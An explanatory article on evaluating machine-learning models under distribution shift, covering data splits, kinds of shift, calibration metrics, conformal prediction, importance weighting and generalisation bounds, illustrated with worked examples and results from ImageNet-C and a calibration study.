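# Uncertainty estimation and robust generalisation benchmarks: why matched train and test splits mislead

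## Train and test splits, distribution shift and uncertainty estimates

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers supply inputs with the correct answers, such as chest scans with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those answers. The developers then test the model on examples they left out of training. These usually come from the same source as the training data, because it is easiest to collect one dataset and divide it at random. Once in use, the model may receive data from another hospital, a later year or a different camera. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*, and they call a model *robust* if it keeps its performance despite the shift. Many models also give an *uncertainty estimate* with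 each prediction, a figure for how likely the prediction is to be wrong. These estimates are important where a person could take over the doubtful cases.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers commonly divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices about it, such as which version to keep or when to stop training. The test set should be used only once, at the end, to estimate the finished model's error. The validation and test sets need to be separate because choosing is a kind of fitting. If a developer tries a hundred settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly due to luck. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021)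 recommends keeping the test set in a "vault", since reusing it appears to void the statistical guarantee.

Researchers openly break this rule with public benchmarks. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that researchers drew training and test data once and kept that pair as the standard for everybody. Thousands of papers have reused such pairs, including those in MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs). The reuse did less harm than Sculley and colleagues had expected.

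The test score is a sound estimate of performance on new examples if all the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair (x, y) of an input and its correct answer is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution p(x, y). Suppose a commuter records the hour, weather and duration of 300 bus trips over a year to predict how long the next one will take. "Identically distributed" means that the route, timetable and traffic patterns are the same for every trip. "Independent" means that one trip's duration gives no extra information about another's, so two trips through the same traffic jam would break the assumption. If the commuter shuffles the records and sets 100 aside, those 100 contain roughly the same mix of Mondays and snow as the other 200. The average error on them is then a fair estimate of the error on one more trip from that year,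 but a poor guide to the error on trips after the company reroutes the bus.

Sculley and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a cornerstone because models pick up correlations and have no built-in way to separate causes from coincidences. Under i.i.d. sampling, every correlation in the training data reappears in the test data with the same strength. The test score is therefore reliable for that distribution, but it doesn't penalise a model for relying on a coincidence. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an anecdote about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one texture and the detector had learned the texture.

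Even a random split can mislead if it shuffles the wrong units. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. Shuffling the recordings puts the same people in both the training and test sets, so the test measures performance on new recordings from people already in the training set. For a claim about new patients, the dataset has only 30 independent units, one per person. Repeating the shuffle many times makes the estimate more stable but does not correct this error.

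### The argument against relying on matched splits

In a *matched split*, all parts follow one distribution. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) argues against relying on such splits, because benchmarks built this way don't allow "robustness to distributional shift and uncertainty quality to both be assessed". The paper introduces two datasets of real shifted data, from brain imaging and shipping.

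Malinin and colleagues argue that data in deployment seldom follow the training distribution, and that models generally do worse the further the data depart from it. A good model should withstand as many of these departures as possible, but they cite the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem) to argue that no model can withstand all of them. A model's uncertainty should therefore be high where it fails, so that a driver can take the wheel or a doctor can read the scan. Checking this requires test data where distribution shift makes the model fail.

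Malinin and colleagues want test sets to include both matched and shifted data, because a model may be accurate and rightly confident on some shifted inputs but inaccurate and rightly uncertain on rare cases within the matched data. They also assume that the model receives no information about which inputs have shifted, since none would be available in deployment.

The idea is older than this wording. The original *Shifts* (2021) paired robustness with uncertainty on weather, translation and driving data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) had already suggested in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that evaluating uncertainty is "most meaningful under conditions of distributional shift", partly because correcting a model's probabilities after training works well on i.i.d. data but can fail under even a mild shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) still make the same complaint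 in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, about comparisons of models that predict quantities such as the strength of concrete.

The word "both" in the Shifts 2.0 sentence matters because a test without shift cannot measure robustness to shift, but it can measure the quality of uncertainty estimates, though only on matched data. Whether that result carries over to shifted data must be tested experimentally.

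### Kinds of distribution shift

Let p be the distribution of the training data and q the distribution of the data in use. A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and distribution shifts are usually classified by which factor changes between p and q. The examples here come from Dive into Deep Learning.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so p(x) ≠ q(x) but p(y | x) = q(y | x). For example, a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs might be given cartoons, in which a drawing of a cat still has the label "cat".

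Under *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same (p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x | y) = q(x | y)). Disease is the standard example, because a disease can spread without any change in its symptoms. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a certain cough, as do 10% of people without flu. If 1% of patients have flu, a patient with the cough has about an 8% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have flu, that chance rises to about 69%. A model that learned its probabilities when flu was rare will therefore greatly underestimate a coughing patient's chance of having flu during an epidemic.

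Under *conditional shift*, also called concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes: p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x). Americans call the same soft drink by different names in different regions, so the right label for a picture of one depends on where the user lives. (The flu example also meets this definition, but label shift has its own name because a stable p(x | y) makes a correction possible.) Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs stays the same while every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa. Nobody could distinguish this from no shift by looking only at the inputs. Uncertainty estimates can't detect it either, so they can't serve as the fallback that Malinin and colleagues propose for failures of robustness.

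Another classification looks at single features of the input. Its two terms, diversity shift and correlation shift, appear in *DecAug* (2020), and Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave them exact definitions. They consider features z that do not determine the answer, such as the colour of a handwritten digit or the style of a drawing. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets. PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, has it whenever one of these styles appears only in the test data. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both datasets but go with different answers. In Colored MNIST the digits are red or green, colour and label are strongly correlated in training, and the correlation flips in the test data. Colour is then a *spurious correlation*: it predicts the answer in the training data and misleads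 elsewhere. Ye and colleagues measure the two shifts as

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features in only one dataset,

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features in both.

Each measure lies between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. With two equally common colours and two labels, D_cor is 0.8 if colour matches the label nine times in ten in training and one time in ten at test.

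Diversity shift and correlation shift do not correspond exactly to covariate shift and conditional shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift, but describes it as test data from a region of inputs absent from training, with the underlying process unchanged. That description looks more like an extreme case of covariate shift. Correlation shift can also occur without conditional shift. If a digit's shape determines its label, then p(y | x) for the whole image is the same in training and test, and only the link between colour and label has reversed. A random split produces neither diversity shift nor correlation shift, apart from sampling noise.

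### Noise and lack of knowledge

The simplest uncertainty estimate for a classifier is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, often called the *maximum softmax probability* (softmax converts a network's raw scores into probabilities). For a model that predicts a number, the estimate is often an interval around the prediction.

The same probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would answer 50% in both cases, but only the uncertainty about the word can be removed beforehand, by looking it up. Uncertainty from noise in the data is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. The boundary between them depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier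 and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the apparent noise disappears. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should rise for inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

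A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The usual summary for classifiers is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

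Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads, with bins 0.2 wide. Three of the bins contain predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

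The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.10, mostly from the top bin, where the model was wrong about one picture at a confidence of 0.92. But the figure depends on how the predictions are binned. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins in its early definition of ECE. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give about 0.18, or 0.24 if the one at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of its two neighbouring bins. Nine predictions is a toy example, but sensitivity to binning is among the most frequent complaints about ECE.

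Pavlovic also shows how a useless forecast can get a perfect ECE. If seven of ten pictures are cats and a model answers "cat, 0.7" every time, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE is 0. *Proper scoring rules* avoid this problem because their expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. One of them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), where lower is better. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating certainty gives 0.30. On the question "cat or not", the model that always answers "cat, 0.7" scores 0.21 and a model that recognises every picture with certainty scores 0, though both have an ECE of 0. The negative log-likelihood, another proper rule, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily,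 which Ovadia and colleagues list as a drawback.

### Error detection and shift detection

*Error detection* depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, and wrong predictions should have higher estimates than right ones. A model with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one is an ideal error detector, but it is badly calibrated if it is often wrong. Good error detection lets a system abstain on the predictions most likely to be wrong.

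*Shift detection*, or out-of-distribution detection, uses uncertainty to separate shifted inputs from matched ones. It suits inputs for which none of the model's possible outputs is correct, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. For other inputs it can conflict with error detection, because a model that predicts accurately on a shifted input should have low uncertainty about it, while shift detection requires high uncertainty.

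### Deep ensembles and conformal prediction

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' outputs. Disagreement between the outputs signals a lack of knowledge, since networks that agree on familiar inputs may well differ where they had no data. Malinin and colleagues used ensembles as their baseline because they suit almost any task and need no advance information about the shift, though they take several times the computation of a single network. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if they have all learned to classify digits by colour and the colours no longer match the labels.

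*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In the common "split" version, the commuter with the bus notes would keep 99 trips out of training, let the model predict them, and sort the 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 11 minutes, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 11 minutes. These intervals contain the true duration at least 95% of the time, whatever the model, as long as the new trip is *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely. I.i.d. data are exchangeable. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all trips, so coverage on snowy mornings can be much lower. Lawal and colleagues point out that a random split makes training and test points exchangeable by construction, so a benchmark with random splits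 tests conformal intervals only under the condition that their guarantee assumes.

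## What a matched test set proves and what it leaves open

A matched test gives a real guarantee about a model, and the guarantee holds however the model works inside. Suppose developers finish a classifier, draw 10,000 fresh examples from the training distribution P and count 1,000 errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to lie from its expected value:

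Pr(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is about 0.0136, so the developers can be 95% confident that the true error on P is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured 10%. This margin is cautious because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For an error rate near 10%, the usual normal approximation gives about 0.6 percentage points. The Brier score is also an average of values between 0 and 1, so the same margin of about 0.014 applies to it.

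If developers measure the error on the same data they used to choose the model, the bound needs another term. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) gives the standard version, in which this term, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the available models could fit random noise. The bound doesn't need this term when developers test one finished model on a fresh test set.

Conformal intervals have a similar bound. Their target coverage of, say, 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn, but they have only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that with a large calibration set, about half of the possible samples produce intervals that fall below the target. They rarely fall far below it, because the chance that the miss rate exceeds its target by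 more than γ is at most exp(−2mγ²) for m calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a 95% coverage target, the developers can be 95% confident that their intervals cover at least 91% of new cases from P.

### The same guarantee under a different distribution

Let Q be the distribution of the data in use. The *total variation distance* TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. "The classifier is wrong" is an event, so

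error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) applies the same step to conformal prediction. The interval containing the true value is also an event, so if the promised coverage is 1 − α, the coverage on Q is at least 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

This bound is useful for small changes. If 5% of a hospital's scans start to come from a new machine and the rest stay as they were, the distance is at most 0.05 and the error can rise by at most five percentage points. But if the hospital replaces all its machines and every new scan has a recognisable trace of the new machines, the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, even if the trace has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The distance is also hard to estimate, which Correia and Louizos call impractical without the densities of both distributions.

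*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a sharper bound for coverage. It replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller.

None of these bounds gives the direction of the change. In a simulation from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the input x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise in the answer has a standard deviation of 1 + x. Conformal intervals built from evenly spread inputs covered 90% of matched cases, as guaranteed, but 94.6% of cases from a distribution with mostly small x. The intervals extend 2.51 either side of the prediction, which works out to coverage of about 99% at x = 0 and about 79% near x = 1, so a shift towards large x would have lowered the coverage. A guarantee of 90% coverage at every input would make the mix of inputs irrelevant. *Conformal Prediction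 Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no method can give this guarantee for all distributions without intervals of infinite expected length.

### Two classifiers with the same matched scores

The total variation bound leaves a wide range of possible errors, and matched scores can't narrow it. In a small example, the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. Under P, 90% of the animals stand on their typical background (grass for cows, sand for camels). Classifier S uses only the animal's shape and misreads it in 10% of pictures, whatever the background. Classifier B uses only the background. Both give a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. Under Q, the background is typical only half the time, and nothing else changes.

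| Shape reading | Background | Share under P | Share under Q | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | typical | 81% | 45% | right | right |
| correct | atypical | 9% | 45% | right | wrong |
| misread | typical | 9% | 5% | wrong | right |
| misread | atypical | 1% | 5% | wrong | wrong |

Under P, both classifiers are right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. Their pairs of confidence and correctness have the same distribution, so any score that depends only on these pairs has the same expected value for both, and a larger test set would not help such a score separate them. Under Q, S keeps its 90% accuracy, but B's accuracy falls to 50% while its confidence remains at 0.9, so B's ECE rises to 0.40 and its Brier score to 0.41.

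The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.40, so the bound allows each classifier an error of up to 10% + 40% = 50%. B's error reaches that limit while S's stays at 10%, so nobody can tighten the bound using only the matched error and the distance.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such cases by showing that the loss of coverage depends on how far the distribution of the model's errors has moved, which can be much less than the distance between the full distributions. A shift in features that the model ignores therefore does no harm. In the example, the distribution of right and wrong answers moves by 0 for S and by 0.40 for B. But calculating how far the errors have moved requires labelled data from Q, and anyone who has enough of it can measure the error there directly.

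Unlabelled pictures from Q don't help much either if one only looks at B's answers, which are half "cow" and half "camel", all with a confidence of 0.9, exactly as under P. Comparing B with S would be more useful, because they disagree on 18% of pictures under P and on 50% under Q. An ensemble that contained both would therefore show a clear rise in disagreement, while an ensemble of ten copies of B would show none.

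We can also tell S and B apart using only the matched pictures, if we record the background of each one. About 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures will have an atypical background, and S is right on about 900 of these while B is right on none. The overall scores don't show this difference because they average over all the pictures, so we would have to suspect that the background matters before we knew to check it.

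### Importance weighting

Developers who know how Q differs from P can go further and estimate the error on Q from matched data. They give each test example the weight w = q/p, the ratio of its density under Q to its density under P, and average the weighted errors. This works because

E_Q[error] = E_P[w · error].

In the example, pictures with a typical background have a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and those with an atypical background have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.10 × 5 = 50% for B and 0.09 × 0.56 + 0.01 × 5 = 10% for S. Both estimates are correct, although the calculations use no pictures from Q.

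Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, is (Σw)² / Σw². This gives about 3,600 for the 10,000 test pictures. If the background had been typical in 99.9% of the training pictures instead of 90%, the effective sample size would be about 40. If it had been typical in all of them, the matched data would contain no cows on sand, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

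Tibshirani and colleagues apply the idea to conformal prediction. The ordinary split version counts every calibration error equally when it sets the width of the intervals. The weighted version gives each calibration error a share of the total weight in proportion to w at that input. The new case also gets a share, which counts as an infinite error. The intervals keep their promised coverage on Q if p(y | x) is the same under P and Q, every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P, and the developers know w up to a constant factor.

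The infinite error widens the interval for unusual inputs. Suppose a commuter has 99 calibration trips, each with a weight of 1, and wants 95% coverage. If the new trip has a weight above about 5.2, it makes up more than 5% of the total weight, and the interval becomes infinite, so the method gives no usable answer.

In practice developers have to estimate the ratio w. They usually train a second classifier to tell the old inputs from unlabelled new ones and use its odds as the estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on aerofoil noise measurements with a shift they had constructed, and it restored coverage to its target, but that dataset has only five input variables. For the general case, Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès showing that estimated weights ŵ reduce coverage by at most ½ E_P|ŵ − w|. If developers ignore the shift and set every weight to 1, this expression is the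 total variation distance again.

The cow-and-camel example shows how hard it can be to estimate the weights. As with the coloured digits, p(y | x) for the whole picture is the same under P and Q, so this is a covariate shift, which Tibshirani and colleagues designed their method to handle. The weights are easy to calculate for labelled test pictures. For a new picture, though, the weight depends on whether the background is typical for *that animal*, so one would have to recognise the animal first, and after that the weight would no longer be needed.

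Even with known weights, a larger shift needs more calibration data. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the data in use. Its density ratio is about 21, and older bounds effectively divide the size of the calibration set by that number. His own bound, for a 5% miss rate, uses the average ratio over the 5% of the new population where the ratio is highest. That average is 5.2, so the loss is about a quarter as severe. He also proves that some loss is unavoidable under any rule for setting the interval width, and that its size depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much the weights vary.

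### Drift and unlabelled data

Barber and colleagues deal with shifts that nobody can specify exactly. Developers choose the weights in advance from a rough idea of which calibration data resemble the new case, for example by giving older data less weight. If the examples are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

2 Σ w̃_i · TV(P_i, Q),

where P_i is the distribution of the i-th calibration example and w̃_i is its share of the total weight.

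If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation with each time step, and each step back in time multiplies an example's weight by ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). This is two percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the bound is ρ^k, which for the same ρ is about 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. Giving old data less weight reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer effective examples, so the intervals tend to get wider. If every calibration example has a weight of 0, no coverage is lost, but the interval is infinite.

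An older bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) is about error rates and applies to a whole set H of candidate classifiers. In the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) uses, it is

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + β.

The term d is twice the largest change between P and Q in how often two classifiers in H disagree. The last term, β, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves. If H contains only S and B, their disagreement goes from 18% on P to 50% on Q, so ½ d is 0.32. S has the lowest sum of errors, 0.10 + 0.10, so β is 0.20. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.20, or 62%, for both classifiers. This is looser than the 50% bound from total variation, but developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs.

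Researchers usually can't estimate β, because *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this takes at least some labelled data from Q. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges that people tend to assume β is small, but warns against ignoring it. If β is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and training on P alone can't be expected to produce a good one for Q.

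Correia and Louizos also try to do without labels. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how much coverage can have changed on average over all target levels. The limits can be loose, and for B they would be nearly useless, since its scores for the two labels are the same under P and Q. They get tighter limits by assuming that the true labels' scores lie between those of random labels and those of labels drawn from the model's probabilities. This held in most of their experiments, but they cannot guarantee it.

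### Shifts that allow no guarantee

All of these methods need P and Q to have inputs in common. Suppose that some kind of input never occurs under P, such as pictures taken at night. Two worlds could then be identical by day, while at night every animal is a cow in one and a camel in the other. The training data and the matched test data have the same distribution in both worlds, so developers would get the same classifier and the same scores. Whatever label the classifier gives a night picture, it is wrong in at least one of them. The same argument works for prediction intervals, because the true value could lie outside any finite interval.

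How a model predicts outside the range of its training data depends on its design. Lawal and colleagues note that tree-based models repeat a constant prediction there, while networks with the common ReLU activation continue in a straight line. Either may happen to be right, and an engineer may have good physical reasons to expect a straight line, but the matched test doesn't supply those reasons. Weighted conformal prediction has an advantage here because its intervals become infinite, at least if the weights are accurate.

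Conditional shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as in the swap of cats and dogs, where a classifier that was always right becomes always wrong. Every weight then equals 1, so weighted conformal prediction gives the same intervals or sets as the ordinary method, with no valid guarantee. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues accounts for this shift only through β, the term that needs labels. Any two classifiers disagree equally often on P and Q, so d is 0, but any classifier's error rates on P and Q add up to 1, so β is 1.

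Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for new domains, such as new hospitals, even if their p(y | x) differs from that of the training domains. They assume that every domain is drawn independently from the same distribution over domains. The average error on new domains is then at most the error on the training domains plus several terms, some of which shrink only as the number of training domains grows. One of these terms is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n training domains, where the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. At 95% confidence, this term alone is more than 100 percentage points for five domains, and it takes about 2,000 domains to bring it below 10.

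Testing a finished classifier is easier than giving guarantees about training, but the number of domains still matters most. If developers test the classifier in 100 randomly chosen new hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 14 points for the average error over all hospitals, however many scans each one supplies. For the next single hospital, Li and colleagues use an inequality that also accounts for the variation between hospitals. If the average error is 10% and its standard deviation between hospitals is 5 points, the error at a new hospital is below about 32% with 95% confidence. Both bounds are very cautious, and real margins may well be smaller, but they show why developers can learn little about a fourth hospital from a large number of scans from three others. Li and colleagues add that validation on held-out examples from known domains overestimates performance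 on new ones, and that developers should hold out whole domains instead.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Malinin and colleagues base their case for uncertainty estimates on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they take to rule out robustness to every shift. Later in the paper they make the narrower claim that no model can be guaranteed to outperform, on every shifted part of a task, models trained on that part.

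The theorem is about an average over all possible targets. Three pictures outside the training data, each showing a cow or a camel, can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever answers a classifier gives, it gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight labellings. So if every labelling is equally likely, no learning method does better than guessing on inputs outside the training data.

Most i.i.d. test data are also outside the training data, in that the exact same picture rarely appears twice. If the theorem ruled out useful robustness to a new scanner or a new city, it would also rule out ordinary machine learning. Machine learning works because the labellings that occur in the world are not a random selection from all conceivable ones, most of which have no pattern. The shifts that occur in the world may not be a random selection either, and the theorem does not limit how well a model can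 do on them.

The theorem also limits uncertainty estimates. Averaged over all labellings, every answer on an unseen input is right half the time, so no estimate can identify wrong answers better than chance. A model could still be calibrated by giving every answer 50% confidence, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which scans a doctor should check. If the theorem were a good reason to give up on robustness, it would be an equally good reason to give up on error detection.

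It is still true that no model withstands every shift, and swapping the cat and dog labels proves it. The swap also proves the later version, since a model trained on the swapped labels would beat any model that was right before the swap. Both proofs need two distributions in which the same input has different correct labels. When one labelling rule is correct for both distributions, as with the cows and camels, a single model can do well on both, and S does so without any training on Q. The case for uncertainty estimates therefore has to rest on how real models fail under real shifts.

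### A strong claim and a defensible one

Malinin and colleagues write in their abstract that standard datasets do not allow robustness and uncertainty quality to be assessed. They leave out the word "both", so the sentence, read literally, means that a matched test cannot assess uncertainty at all.

A matched test can detect overconfidence. Suppose a third classifier gives the same answers as S but with a confidence of 0.99. On a matched test, it would be right only 90% of the time, so its ECE would be 0.09. A matched test can also show whether a model is less confident about the pictures it gets wrong. S and B both fail at this, since their confidence never changes. Such results matter because the data in use may stay close to P for a long time, and because even matched data include rare and difficult cases.

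A matched test measures calibration and error detection only for matched data. This is a serious limitation because the model that does better on matched data can do worse under shift. Consider a version of B that gives the same answers with a confidence of 0.5. On matched data, its ECE is 0.40 and B's is 0, so developers would prefer B. Under Q, its ECE is 0 and B's is 0.40. Such reversals are possible in theory, for accuracy or for calibration, but we can't determine from theory how often they happen among models that people actually train.

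## Experiments with artificially altered test data

Researchers can look for such reversals by altering a matched test set. If they blur the test photographs and change nothing else, they know exactly what has shifted, still have the correct answers, and can make the shift as strong as they like. Several influential experiments from 2019 and 2020 used this method.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (such as grain from low light), blur (such as from a moving camera), weather (including snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation). Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of the test set, all with the original labels.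 A program generates the corruptions and varies them where possible, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs.

Networks should not be trained on the corruptions used to test them. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other blurs, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would overstate the network's robustness. They supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and mud spatter, for tuning.

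Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of the errors would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error* (mCE), where lower is better. A second score, the *relative mCE*, first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, so it measures only the increase in error. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and another network's from 23.9% to 62%. The second network's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%. Its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or about 104%, because its error rose by slightly more than AlexNet's.

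| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |

ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but about 77% as many on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the relative scores that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust when measured by the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps on corrupted photographs. It keeps 38 of its 76.1 points, or 50%, while AlexNet keeps 20 of 56.5, about 35%.

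The table also shows ResNet-50 beating DenseNet-121 on clean photographs but losing to it on corrupted ones. The reversal is small, though, and networks with fewer clean errors generally had a lower mCE too.

### Calibration under increasing shift

ImageNet-C's scores measure only accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues used its corruptions and other alterations to test whether models that are well calibrated on matched data remain so when the test data shifts.

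| Data | Task | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | recognise a digit | digits rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | classify a photograph | 16 corruptions at five severities |
| 20 Newsgroups | find the topic of a message | messages on ten topics absent from training |
| Criteo | predict a click on an advertisement | category values replaced at random, with increasing probability |
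| Bacterial DNA | identify the class of bacteria | sequences from 60 classes absent from training |

The simplest method in the comparison was an ordinary network that used its maximum softmax probability as its confidence. *Temperature scaling* corrects that probability after training by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that works best on matched validation data. The scaling never changes the predicted class. If the raw scores for two classes are 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 0.98, and with T = 2 it falls to 0.88.

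Ovadia and colleagues compared these two methods with deep ensembles of ten networks and with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network and averages over many passes. They also tried stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and versions of dropout and SVI that require less computation because they affect only the last layer.

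The researchers calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) on every altered version of the photograph and advertisement test sets. The table gives the quartiles for four of the methods.

| Data | Quartile of ECE | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
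| | upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| | upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| | upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Developers who looked only at clean or slightly damaged photographs could easily choose the method that does worse on badly damaged ones. Temperature scaling probably does worse on these because its temperature, T, is fixed. T corrects the network's overconfidence on clean photographs but doesn't increase when a blur makes the network less accurate.

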